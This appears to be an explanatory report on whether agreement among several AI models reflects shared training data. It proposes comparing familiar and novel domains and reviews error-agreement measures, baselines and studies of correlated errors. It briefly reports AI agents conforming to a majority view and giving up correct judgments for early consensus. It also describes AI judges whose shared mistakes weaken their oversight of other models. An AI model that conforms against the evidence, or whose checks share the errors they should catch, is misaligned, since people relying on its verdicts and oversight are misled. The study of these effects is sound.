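# Testing Whether AI Models Agree Only Because They Share Training Data: Evaluation on Novel Domains

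## Why agreement between models may not be independent evidence

Large language models are AI systems that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in very large collections of writing. Developers then train them further, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that they follow instructions. The writing, examples and ratings together make up a model's training corpus. A model's wrong answers read as fluently as its correct ones, so many developers and users now put the same question to several models and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. A multi-model system is any such arrangement, in which several AI models answer, vote, debate or judge, and a rule, a person or another model combines their outputs.

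The reasoning behind such systems is sound when its conditions hold. Two people who give the same account of an accident are more convincing than one if they saw it from different street corners, but not if they read about it in the same newspaper. Models from different companies may be closer to the newspaper readers, because their training corpora can overlap. One way to test this is to question the same models about a novel domain, a body of facts, rules or tasks that is almost entirely absent from all of their training corpora, and see whether they still agree.

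### Voting, debate and panels of judges

Majority voting is the simplest way to combine models' answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with fifteen models on a benchmark of legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that missed a question mostly chose the same wrong option, and the vote count could not show when a minority was right.

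In a debate, models see one another's arguments and may revise their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave 50 opinion questions on political and social issues to committees of two or three models, some of which mixed models from different developers. Members first answered alone, then replied to one another under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But in every configuration, members ended with the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. The questions have no correct answer, so the result leaves open whether debate improves accuracy, but it suggests that agreement at the end of a debate may be mostly agreement that existed before it.

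AI models can serve as a panel of judges that grades the work of other systems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their majority verdict with that of 100 human annotators. The panel matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone matched it on 71.8%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) explain in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that developers often keep an example for training new models only if enough judges agree on it, so an error that the judges share can pass into the next model.

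Consumer products now show users where models agree. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, the search company Perplexity sends a query to three models and tabulates where they agree and differ. Microsoft's Council, which gauravanand (2026) announced on the company's blog in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, has one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model each write a full report. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, and Microsoft tells users that they can then choose an output "with higher confidence". Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* states that a finding is a stronger signal if both models reach it independently than if only one does. The two models do run separately, and neither sees the other's draft, but this doesn't make their errors independent, because both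 may have learned the same mistake from shared training data.

People rely on agreement even when it is uninformative. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 participants judge used-car prices with AI advice, and showed some of them the system's two separate assessments, one based on photographs and the other on specifications. The researchers chose the cases so that the final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more often, whether or not it was correct, while seeing them disagree made no difference to their decisions. Both assessments came from one system, so the experiment applies to separate models only by analogy. In experiments with 348 people, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used panels of one, three or five AI advisers,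 each right 70% of the time. Three advisers helped people more than one did, but five helped no more than three. High consensus led people to rely on the advice too much, and a single dissenting adviser reduced this effect. The advisers were small decision trees, all built from one set of 500 training cases.

### A worked example with three models

Suppose three models answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model is right 70% of the time and chooses each wrong option 10% of the time. If the models err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right on 78.4% of questions, 8.4 percentage points more than any one model.

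Unanimous agreement is much stronger evidence, because correct answers always match while independent errors are spread across different wrong options. All three models are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance that they all pick the same particular wrong option is 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.003 across the three wrong options. The models therefore agree unanimously on 34.6% of questions, and they are right in 0.343 / 0.346, or about 99%, of those cases.

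Now suppose that the three models always give the same answer. The majority answer and the unanimous answer are then both right 70% of the time, the same as for any one model, so the second and third models add no evidence.

In intermediate cases, the models answer some share of the questions from a common source that is right 70% of the time, and their errors on the rest are independent.

| Questions answered from a common source | Majority right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
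|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 34.6% | 99.1% |
| One in five | 76.7% | 47.7% | 86.9% |
| Half | 74.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| All | 70.0% | 100% | 70.0% |

Each model is 70% accurate in every row, so testing the models one at a time would not reveal any difference between the rows. As the models answer more questions from a common source, unanimous answers become more common but are weaker evidence of correctness. When the models use a common source for one question in five, the error rate of unanimous answers rises from under 1% to 13%.

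Kohli's panel of nine judges showed such a gap. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and on those they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time. Adding judges does not close such a gap, because a shared bias can move many agents to the same wrong answer at once, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out.

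The assumption that errors spread evenly also matters. In open-ended mathematics, wrong derivations can produce many different values, so the right answer can receive the most votes even if each attempt succeeds less than half the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this argument in defence of voting. When a multiple-choice question has one tempting wrong option, however, the errors concentrate on that option.

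### Where agreement can come from

Models can give the same answer for at least six reasons. Users hope the reason is that the answer is true and each model could infer it from the question. This does happen, and agreement can be useful evidence. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small program to predict which of three models' answers was correct, and measures of how closely the answers agreed were among its most useful inputs. On average, the program beat the best single model by 4.6 percentage points and a plain majority vote by 8.1, though on only 200 test questions from each of four benchmarks. It learned from labelled examples when to trust agreement. The majority vote, which used no such examples, did worse on average than the best single model.

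Models may also agree because they learned the same facts or misconceptions in training. Three models that repeat one encyclopedia entry are no stronger evidence than the entry itself, even when it is correct. If the models learned the same misconception, they agree on an error. TruthfulQA, one of Kallem's benchmarks, consists of questions that have a plausible wrong answer based on a popular false belief.

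Models may also agree because they had similar post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This stage can lead several models to give the same kinds of answers, such as cautious or conventional ones. Hossain and colleagues list shared post-training procedures as a possible cause of shared errors. But when they fine-tuned three small models with one such procedure, the models' errors became slightly less alike, so that procedure alone does not seem to explain much of the overlap.

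Models may also agree because they share an architecture or learning method. Two networks with the same design and training method could generalize to new cases in similar ways even if they learned from different text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also among more accurate models. Models from one developer tend to share data as well as design, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Copies of a single model can even make identical choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that ran on the same model and started at the same time gave their separate branches of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

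An ambiguous question or a mistaken answer key can cause every competent model to be marked wrong in the same way. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators had disagreed, and on 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges departed from the human majority. Some of those cases may reflect a blind spot the models share, and others may involve a sentence that people also read in two ways. Uneven difficulty has a similar but milder effect, because models tend to succeed together on easy questions and fail together on hard ones, whatever data they were trained on.

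Once models read one another's answers, their agreement is also partly a result of influence. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reported on research in which AI agents adopted the popular view without being told to, and on two later preprints suggesting that the same mechanism can lead them to wrong answers. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on choices in which the facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better. Most of the models tested chose the better option in only 17% to 36% of discussions, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The strongest model, Mythos 5, reached about 85%.

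Discussion has a further limit if the participants are copies of one model. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, and had them decide over two rounds whether a text supported a claim. Such a panel can notice a detail that one member missed, or change how strict it is, but no member can supply a source that the others lack. Arguments in the second round mostly stayed close to those in the first, and whichever role spoke first tended to pull the panel towards its preferred verdict.

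Overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar design all give models a shared prior, which is a common tendency towards certain answers before they see the evidence in a question. Agreement that comes from shared priors, rather than from models reaching the truth independently, is a shared-prior artefact. An apparent benefit of combining models can also be a shared-prior artefact. Suppose that three models have each memorised most of the answers to a published exam, with different gaps. A vote will fill the gaps and raise the score, but the gain will vanish on an exam that was not in their training data.

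### Taking away the shared reading

The proposed test removes one of these sources of agreement and measures the agreement that remains. Researchers give the same models two sets of questions under the same voting rule. One set covers a familiar subject, and the other covers a novel domain, such as the tax code of an invented country, with the full code supplied alongside each question. The models can still reason their way to the right answer, so they should still agree on correct answers to the extent that they can apply the code. But they can no longer recall a common answer or repeat a common mistake about this particular code. If their wrong answers clustered on the familiar subject but scatter on the novel one, shared training data is a plausible explanation for the clustering. If the models still choose the same wrong options as each other on the novel questions, something else must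 be at least part of the cause.

The test does not remove the effects of post-training and architecture, because both stay the same throughout. Researchers can prevent models from influencing each other's answers by recording every answer before any discussion begins, and they can find flawed questions by checking the questions and the answer key.

A domain's novelty depends on its overlap with a model's training corpus, meaning how much of the test material, or material close to it, appears there. Overlap can occur at three levels: the test item itself, the facts or rules behind it, and the general form of the task. In a test on Colombian law, for example, the corpus may contain a past exam question and its answer, word for word or rephrased, which researchers call contamination. Even if the question is new, the corpus may contain the statute that settles it, along with commentaries and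 popular misreadings. And even if the statute were new, the corpus would still contain many other multiple-choice questions that ask the reader to apply a legal rule to a case.

A newly written exam on Colombian law ensures only that models haven't seen the exact questions in training. Models that learned the same misreading of a statute will still agree on it. With an invented legal code, models can't have learned the specific rules either, provided the code is more than a real one with the names changed. If it closely resembles real law, models may fill its gaps with rules common in real legal systems, and they will tend to fill them the same way.

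The form of a task is much harder to make new than its items and rules, because a model has to understand a question before it can answer it. A domain with new items and rules can therefore count as novel even though its form is familiar. Habits tied to that form, such as favoring the longest or most carefully qualified option, can then lead models to agree even on questions about a fictional country.

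## What a comparison of familiar and novel domains can show

Models with similar answering habits can agree even on questions about a fictional country, so an agreement rate from a novel domain is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers also need the same models' agreement rate on a familiar domain and an estimate of how often the models would agree by chance. They can then treat the test as an experiment in which, ideally, only the familiarity of the subject changes.

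### Setting up the experiment

The models' versions, their settings and the rule for combining their answers should stay the same for the familiar and novel question sets. The questions should also have the same format, because format affects how often wrong answers coincide. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from different developers answer each question once without seeing one another's work. On 60 competition mathematics problems, which have whole-number answers, the models never all gave the same wrong answer. On a general knowledge test with ten answer options, they did so on 14.3% of questions. Liu attributes the high figure to multiple choice, which forces wrong answers to coincide, though that can't be the whole explanation because the figure was only 3.0% on a science test with four options. Still, comparing open-ended questions in one domain with multiple-choice questions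 in the other would mix the effects of format and familiarity.

Any material in the prompt should also match. If the novel questions come with an invented tax code, the familiar ones should come with a real tax code of similar length. Otherwise, the novel set will also test how well models read long documents. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends testing such side skills separately. It found that 21.1% of the benchmarks require specific output formats, which can themselves be difficult for models.

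Researchers should record first answers before any discussion. If the system uses debate, they can calculate the results separately from the first and final answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effect of combining answers from the effect of communication, and finds that majority voting accounts for most of the gains seen in debate. In one debate format tested in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), strong models paired with weaker ones gave up correct judgments to reach an early consensus.

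The experiment measures excess agreement and gain. Excess agreement is how much more often models choose the same wrong answer than chance predicts. Gain is the accuracy of the combined system minus the accuracy of its best member. It can be negative, as it was for the fifteen-model vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

The gain can be negative even when models err independently. Suppose three models with independent errors are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, 10.8 points below the best member, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one. The gain can therefore change between domains just because the models' abilities become more or less equal, so researchers need to look at excess agreement too. They should also choose the best member using a separate set of questions, because the top scorer on the test itself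 may owe part of its lead to luck, which would make the gain look too small.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers have proposed several measures of how alike two models are, and these measures can give very different values for the same answers. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each with four options, and each model gets 70 right. Both are right on 60 questions, exactly one is right on 20, and both are wrong on the other 20, including 12 where they choose the same wrong option.

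Error agreement is the simplest measure for this purpose:

error agreement = questions with the same wrong answer / questions that both models get wrong

In the example it is 12/20, or 60%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses this measure because two accurate models will give the same answer to most questions just by being right. If models chose wrong options uniformly at random, they would match with probability 1/(k − 1) on a question with k options. With four options, this baseline is one third, so excess agreement in the example is about 27 percentage points. When questions have different numbers of options, the baseline is the average of 1/(k − 1) across the questions. It was 0.127 for one of the paper's datasets, in which most questions had ten options.

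Cohen's kappa is an older statistic for agreement between two raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the raters give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In the example, p_o is 72%. If each model uses the four letters equally often, p_e is 25% and kappa is 0.63.

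Kappa works well for fixed categories such as "true" and "false". *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that multiple-choice letters are different because the options could appear in any order, so option B in one question has nothing to do with option B in the next. Kappa also rises when both models are accurate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have a kappa of 0.75 on such questions.

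Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which has the same form as kappa but bases chance agreement on accuracy:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

To compute the observed agreement, c_obs, researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products for each question, and average the sums over questions. The terms a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. If a developer does not reveal probabilities, researchers can assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others, and a₁ and a₂ then equal the models' accuracies. In the example, c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, and CAPA is 0.42.

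CAPA builds on error consistency, which treats two models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. CAPA distinguishes identical wrong answers from different ones, but it also counts agreement on correct answers, so it is not purely a measure of shared mistakes.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, leave out questions that both models get right. Their measure is correlated wrong-answer agreement, or CWA:

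CWA = pairs of answers that are wrong and identical / pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong

Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers compare all 25 resulting pairs. This captures cases in which a model chooses a tempting wrong option only some of the time. With one answer per question, as in the example, CWA is 12/40, or 30%. The expected value under independence is

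CWA_exp = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and h is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Tieman and Markou then correct for chance using the same form as kappa. If h is 0.5, the expected value in the example is 9% and the corrected score is 0.23.

| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error agreement | 60% | 33% | 27 points of excess |
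| Cohen's kappa | 72% | 25% | 0.63 |
| Error consistency | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
| CAPA | 72% | 52% | 0.42 |
| CWA | 30% | 9% | 0.23 |

All five rows describe the same 100 questions, so researchers can compare two domains only if they use the same measure for both. Error agreement is probably the best main measure, because accuracy is likely to differ between a familiar and a novel domain, and the other measures also depend on how often the models are right together or fail together.

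Models can fail together merely because some questions are harder than others. Liu gives a formula for the probability that all M models in a panel choose the same wrong answer:

s^M × average of (1 − p)^M

Here p is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, and s is the chance that a model picks the most tempting wrong answer when it errs. If p is 70% for each of three models on every question, all three fail on 2.7% of questions. If p is 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, their average accuracy is still 70%, but all three fail on 6.3%. Unanimous errors more than double although s has not changed. CWA would rise too, since it combines shared failure with the choice of the same wrong answer, as Tieman and Markou acknowledge.

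### Choosing a baseline

A similarity score means little until researchers know what unrelated models would score. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes this problem in research comparing models' internal representations of concepts, where some metrics give a similarity above zero even to two random models that have not been trained on any data.

For error agreement, the even-spread baseline of 1/(k − 1) is too low if some wrong options are more attractive than others. Suppose that 70% of wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last. Two models that choose independently with these probabilities will match on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the questions that both get wrong. Measured against a baseline of one third, they would wrongly appear to have about 21 percentage points of excess agreement.

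*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The paper examines cases where most of a model's repeated answers to a question agreed on a wrong answer. For GPT-4.1, a baseline that spread errors evenly reproduced only 34% to 55% of this agreement. On a multiple-choice science test, a baseline that used the model's own preferences on each question, estimated from separate runs, reproduced 81% to 93%. These percentages describe repeated answers from one model and may not carry over to agreement between different models, but the even-spread assumption fails for the same reason in both cases.

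Tieman and Markou estimate the attraction of each wrong option from other models. They tested 38 models, and for each pair they calculated h from the wrong answers of the remaining 36. For a single question the formula is

h = Σ b(b − 1) / [B(B − 1)]

where b is the number of wrong answers that went to a particular option, B is the total number of wrong answers, and the sum runs over the wrong options. If ten wrong answers split 7, 2 and 1, h is (42 + 2 + 0)/90, or 49%.

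This baseline has a drawback for comparing domains. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from the same websites, the misconception raises both the baseline and the observed agreement, so the subtraction removes it. The result shows whether two models are more alike than models in general, but it is little evidence of whether models in general share a prior. Zhang and colleagues' baseline has a similar limit, and they state that they cannot tell whether a preference for a wrong answer comes from shared training.

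A baseline that assumes errors are spread evenly across the wrong options tends to overstate the role of shared training, because the question itself makes some wrong options tempting. A baseline drawn from other models tends to understate that role. Researchers can report both and check whether the difference between domains appears with each. They could also use people's answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option is, although people may hold the same misconceptions that models learned from human writing.

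Two models can also make matching errors because both tend to choose the same letter, such as A, when they are unsure. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of science questions and found that part of a model's consistency across repeated answers depended on the options' positions. Researchers can remove most of this effect by shuffling the options separately for each model and comparing the content of the chosen options. A shared preference for A then usually leads the models to different answers. If the models have already answered with the options in the same order, researchers can compare their agreement with a baseline that preserves how often each model chooses each letter.

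Larger panels need yet another baseline, because the most popular wrong option will get more than an even share of the answers by luck alone. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) puts that option's expected share at about 23% when 37 models choose at random among nine wrong options, roughly twice the 11% that an even split would give.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 200 questions in each domain that two models both get wrong. They choose the same wrong answer on 60% of these in the familiar domain and 40% in the novel domain. The baseline, which accounts for some wrong options being more attractive than others, is 35% in both. Excess agreement therefore falls by 20 percentage points, from 25 to 5.

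The standard error of this difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 4.9 points. If the baseline is known exactly, the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 30 points. The data support a real drop, though its size is uncertain. They do not show that excess agreement remains in the novel domain, because the interval there runs from about −2 to 12 points.

With only 46 such questions in each domain, the standard error is about 10.2 points and the interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 40 points, so the same percentages would be compatible with almost no change or a very large one.

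A test can easily end up with a sample of 46. Two models that are each right 70% of the time and err independently are both wrong on 9% of questions, so a test of 500 questions yields about 45 usable ones. Reaching 200 usable questions would take about 2,200 questions per domain, or 800 if each model is right half the time.

The assumption about the baseline matters as much as the sample size. If the familiar questions have more tempting wrong options, the baseline might be 45% there and 33% in the novel domain. Excess agreement would then be 15 points in the familiar domain and 7 in the novel one, and the difference would shrink from 20 points to 8. Even with 200 questions per domain, the interval for that difference would run from about −2 to 18 points, and uncertainty about the baselines would widen it further.

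The simple formula also treats every question as a separate piece of evidence. If ten questions depend on one rule of an invented tax code, a single misreading can produce ten matching errors. To calculate the interval in that case, researchers should resample whole rules with all their questions. Panels with many models raise a similar problem. The 38 models in Tieman and Markou's study form 703 pairs, but each model belongs to 37 of them, so the researchers resampled models instead of pairs.

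Ignoring such dependence can change conclusions. Hossain and colleagues studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and estimated that they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. Many benchmark papers give readers no way to judge this risk, since only 16.0% of those Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

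### Interpreting the results

Each combination of the two outcomes has a most likely explanation, though none of them is conclusive.

| Excess agreement in the novel domain | Gain in the novel domain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower | Same or higher | Models shared mistakes about the familiar subject, and a vote works at least as well without them |
| Much lower | Lower | The familiar gain came partly from pooling memorised answers, or the novel questions are too hard for a vote to help |
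| About the same | About the same | The agreement comes from something other than knowledge of the subject, such as post-training, architecture or question format |
| Higher | Lower | Models fall back on the same default answer or misread the supplied rules in the same way |

The drop from 25 points to 5 in the worked example would fit either of the first two rows. If the vote also kept its advantage over the best member, the models' shared errors would look specific to the familiar subject, and we would have good reason to trust the vote on new material. If the advantage vanished, the vote's success on familiar questions might be an artefact of shared priors.

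Error agreement could also be lower in a novel domain because its questions are harder, even if shared training data plays no part. Where models are accurate, many of the questions they still get wrong are likely to have a tempting wrong answer. In a harder domain, they also miss ordinary questions, on which they may guess and give different wrong answers.

Difficulty is hard to match across the two domains because unfamiliarity itself makes questions harder for a model. If researchers choose sets that are equally hard for people who have never studied either subject and have the rules in front of them, models will probably score higher on the familiar set. If researchers instead choose sets on which models are equally accurate, the novel questions might need simpler reasoning. It is better to write easy and hard questions for both domains and compare error agreement at several levels of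 accuracy. If agreement is lower in the novel domain at every level, difficulty becomes a less plausible explanation for the difference.

The comparison breaks down when every model scores near zero. Three models that are each right 5% of the time and err independently will produce a correct majority on only 0.7% of questions. Voting does worse than any single model even though the errors are unrelated, so its failure to improve accuracy is not evidence of a shared prior. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because many wrong answers may be blank or unreadable, and a scoring program that gives them all the same label will record perfect agreement. The same problem appears on multiple-choice questions when scores are close to the guessing rate. Very high scores leave too few shared errors to measure. Researchers can avoid both extremes by testing the questions first and adjusting them until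 the models score in the middle range.

A rulebook in the prompt is also a source that the models share. If a clause in an invented tax code is ambiguous, several models may misread it in the same way, even though none has seen it before. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports that shared input can coordinate models even on tasks that call for random choices. To test for this effect, researchers can give the models different versions of the code, with the sections reordered and the sentences reworded. If matching errors become rarer, the wording probably caused some of them. If they persist, the models may be filling gaps in the code with rules from real tax law.

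### Exposure of one model and exposure of several

A domain designed to be novel may still include material from the models' training data. How much this affects the comparison depends on how many of the models were trained on that material.

If only one model was exposed, the exposure mainly distorts that model's score. Suppose again that three models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, and that one of them has also memorised the correct answers to one question in five. Its accuracy rises to 76%, while the majority's accuracy rises from 78.4% to 80.9%. The majority's gain over the best model falls from 8.4 points to 4.9, even though the models' errors are no more correlated than before.

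Shared exposure can create the agreement that the experiment is supposed to measure. If one of the three models has learned a false answer to a question, the other two can still outvote it, and they will both be right 49% of the time. If two models have learned the same false answer, they form a majority and the vote is wrong whatever the third model answers. A check for overlap should therefore record which models may have seen each question, because average exposure would not distinguish these two cases.

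Error agreement can't detect all forms of shared exposure. If two models have both memorised the correct answer to a question, the calculation excludes that question because neither model gets it wrong. Their agreement looks like independent confirmation and raises the accuracy of the vote. Researchers can check for this effect, and for gains from pooling separately memorised answers, by recalculating the results using only questions that no model is likely to have seen.

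### The closest existing study

No published study appears to have run the whole comparison on one multi-model system. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) comes closest. Douven asked 15 models to estimate the probability of events from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. The main set contained 208 questions with known outcomes, some of which the models could have seen in training. A second set contained 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after every model's training cutoff.

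Douven scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On the main set, the simple average of all 15 models scored 0.266, slightly better than the best single model at 0.273. On the later questions, the simple average scored 0.313 and was right on only 51.1% of questions. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. This is another form of the near-zero problem, and it makes the effect of novelty on the simple average hard to interpret.

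Combining the models still helped when the weights came from data. Douven fitted two statistical methods to the 160 older questions, and both scored better than every individual model on the 94 later ones, at 0.241 and 0.264. The better method gave more weight to models whose errors were less like those of the others. The models' errors on unseen questions thus differed enough for a well-chosen rule to outperform each model alone, although the better score was only slightly below 0.25.

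The study also suggests how much exposure can raise a single model's score. For eleven of the models, some questions in the main set were settled before the model's training cutoff, and each model was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those questions than on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of the earlier questions and 44.2% of the later ones. The two groups contain different questions, so part of each gap may be due to how difficult the questions were.

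Douven measured the correlation between models' errors only on the 94 later questions, so the study does not show whether errors were more correlated on familiar questions. The two sets also share 48 questions, and the main set was not equally familiar to all the models. Up to eleven could have learned the outcomes of the oldest questions, but none could have learned those of the newest. Grouping the questions by how many models could have known the outcome, and measuring error correlation in each group, would come much closer to the full test.

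## Evidence that shared training data makes models agree

Nobody appears to have run the full comparison, so the evidence that shared training data causes agreement is less direct. Many studies measure how often existing models make the same mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. A few experiments train small models on data whose overlap the researchers control. These experiments are better evidence about causes, but their models are much less like the ones people use.

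### Shared mistakes on ordinary benchmarks

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses data from two public leaderboards to measure how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed on wrong answers more often than if they had chosen at random.

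Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, so using one to check the other would have been almost useless. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

The researchers also used regression to estimate how error agreement varies with company, architecture and accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 5 points more agreement on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM. When 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of resumes and job descriptions matched, it was also true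 that the more accurate the models were, the more their ratings departed from human ratings in the same direction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that Goel and colleagues, using their CAPA measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem for multi-model systems, because developers usually want to combine the strongest models available. It also affects AI judges, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. In the HELM data, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

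*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* had already found strong agreement on errors in 2024, when it compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions in many subjects. It expressed each pair's error agreement as a number of standard deviations above chance. The lowest score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15. These scores depend on sample size as well as on the strength of the effect. A typical pair had about 4,600 shared errors, so a score of 13 means that agreement was only about 6 percentage points above chance. That is far below the 30 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, perhaps because the two studies tested different sets of models.

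In a July 2026 audit, Ding looked for shared errors between newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The audit mainly measured how consistently OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models repeated their own answers to graduate-level science questions. In an exploratory check, Ding added three Claude models and found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than their individual preferences for particular options would predict. Ding reports this excess only for the two smaller tiers of models, so it does not confirm that the strongest models are the most alike.

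Tieman and Markou (September 2026) asked whether differences in how models write can predict which pairs will fail together. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compression program. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when the program compresses them together than when it compresses them separately. The measure is called normalised compression distance:

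NCD = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two texts, and C(xy) is the compressed size of both together. If the texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they share no patterns, the joint size is about 900 bytes and the distance is about 1. The researchers also scrambled the order of the bytes in each response and repeated the calculation, so that they could subtract the part of the distance that came only from the mix of characters.

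Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer failures on ten benchmarks whose questions were not used in the measurement. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and for similarity in meaning between responses, the rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, although the interval included zero on six. The chance-corrected score for shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference by itself.

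The correlation is modest, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than the baseline predicted. Tieman and Markou say their measure infers differences in the processes that generate text, but it uses only the text. Two models could write differently because of their training data, their post-training or the settings their developers chose.

### Explanations that benchmark results cannot separate

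Most developers do not disclose their training data, so none of these studies could include it as a variable. The researchers had to use company and architecture as rough substitutes, and neither isolates the effect of shared data. Models with the same base architecture may also be versions of one original model. For example, when two Llama models from Meta were both wrong on a HELM question, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because Meta built one on the other's language model.

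Mistakes in the answer key can also make models appear to share errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer on seven questions. For six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. The paper treats such questions as exceptional, but even a few can greatly affect error agreement, especially among accurate models.

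Suppose two accurate models answer 1,000 four-option questions, and their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options. The answer key is wrong on 50 questions. On most of those 50, both models will give the true answer, and the scoring program will count each of these matching answers as a shared mistake.

| Accuracy of each model | Error agreement with a correct key | Error agreement when 5% of the key is wrong |
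|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33% | 43% |
| 80% | 33% | 55% |
| 90% | 33% | 78% |

As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so questions with wrong answer keys account for more of their apparent errors. Error agreement then rises with accuracy even if the models share no real mistakes. This could explain some of the pattern that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Goel and colleagues found, though nobody appears to have measured how much. Researchers could find out by checking the answer key for every question that several strong models miss in the same way.

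Difficulty can produce the same pattern, because the questions that accurate models still get wrong tend to have a plausible wrong option. Models may choose that option because their training data contains the same misconception. But an option that results from a common arithmetic mistake would be plausible to any model, whatever its training data, and to many people.

### Agreement on open-ended requests

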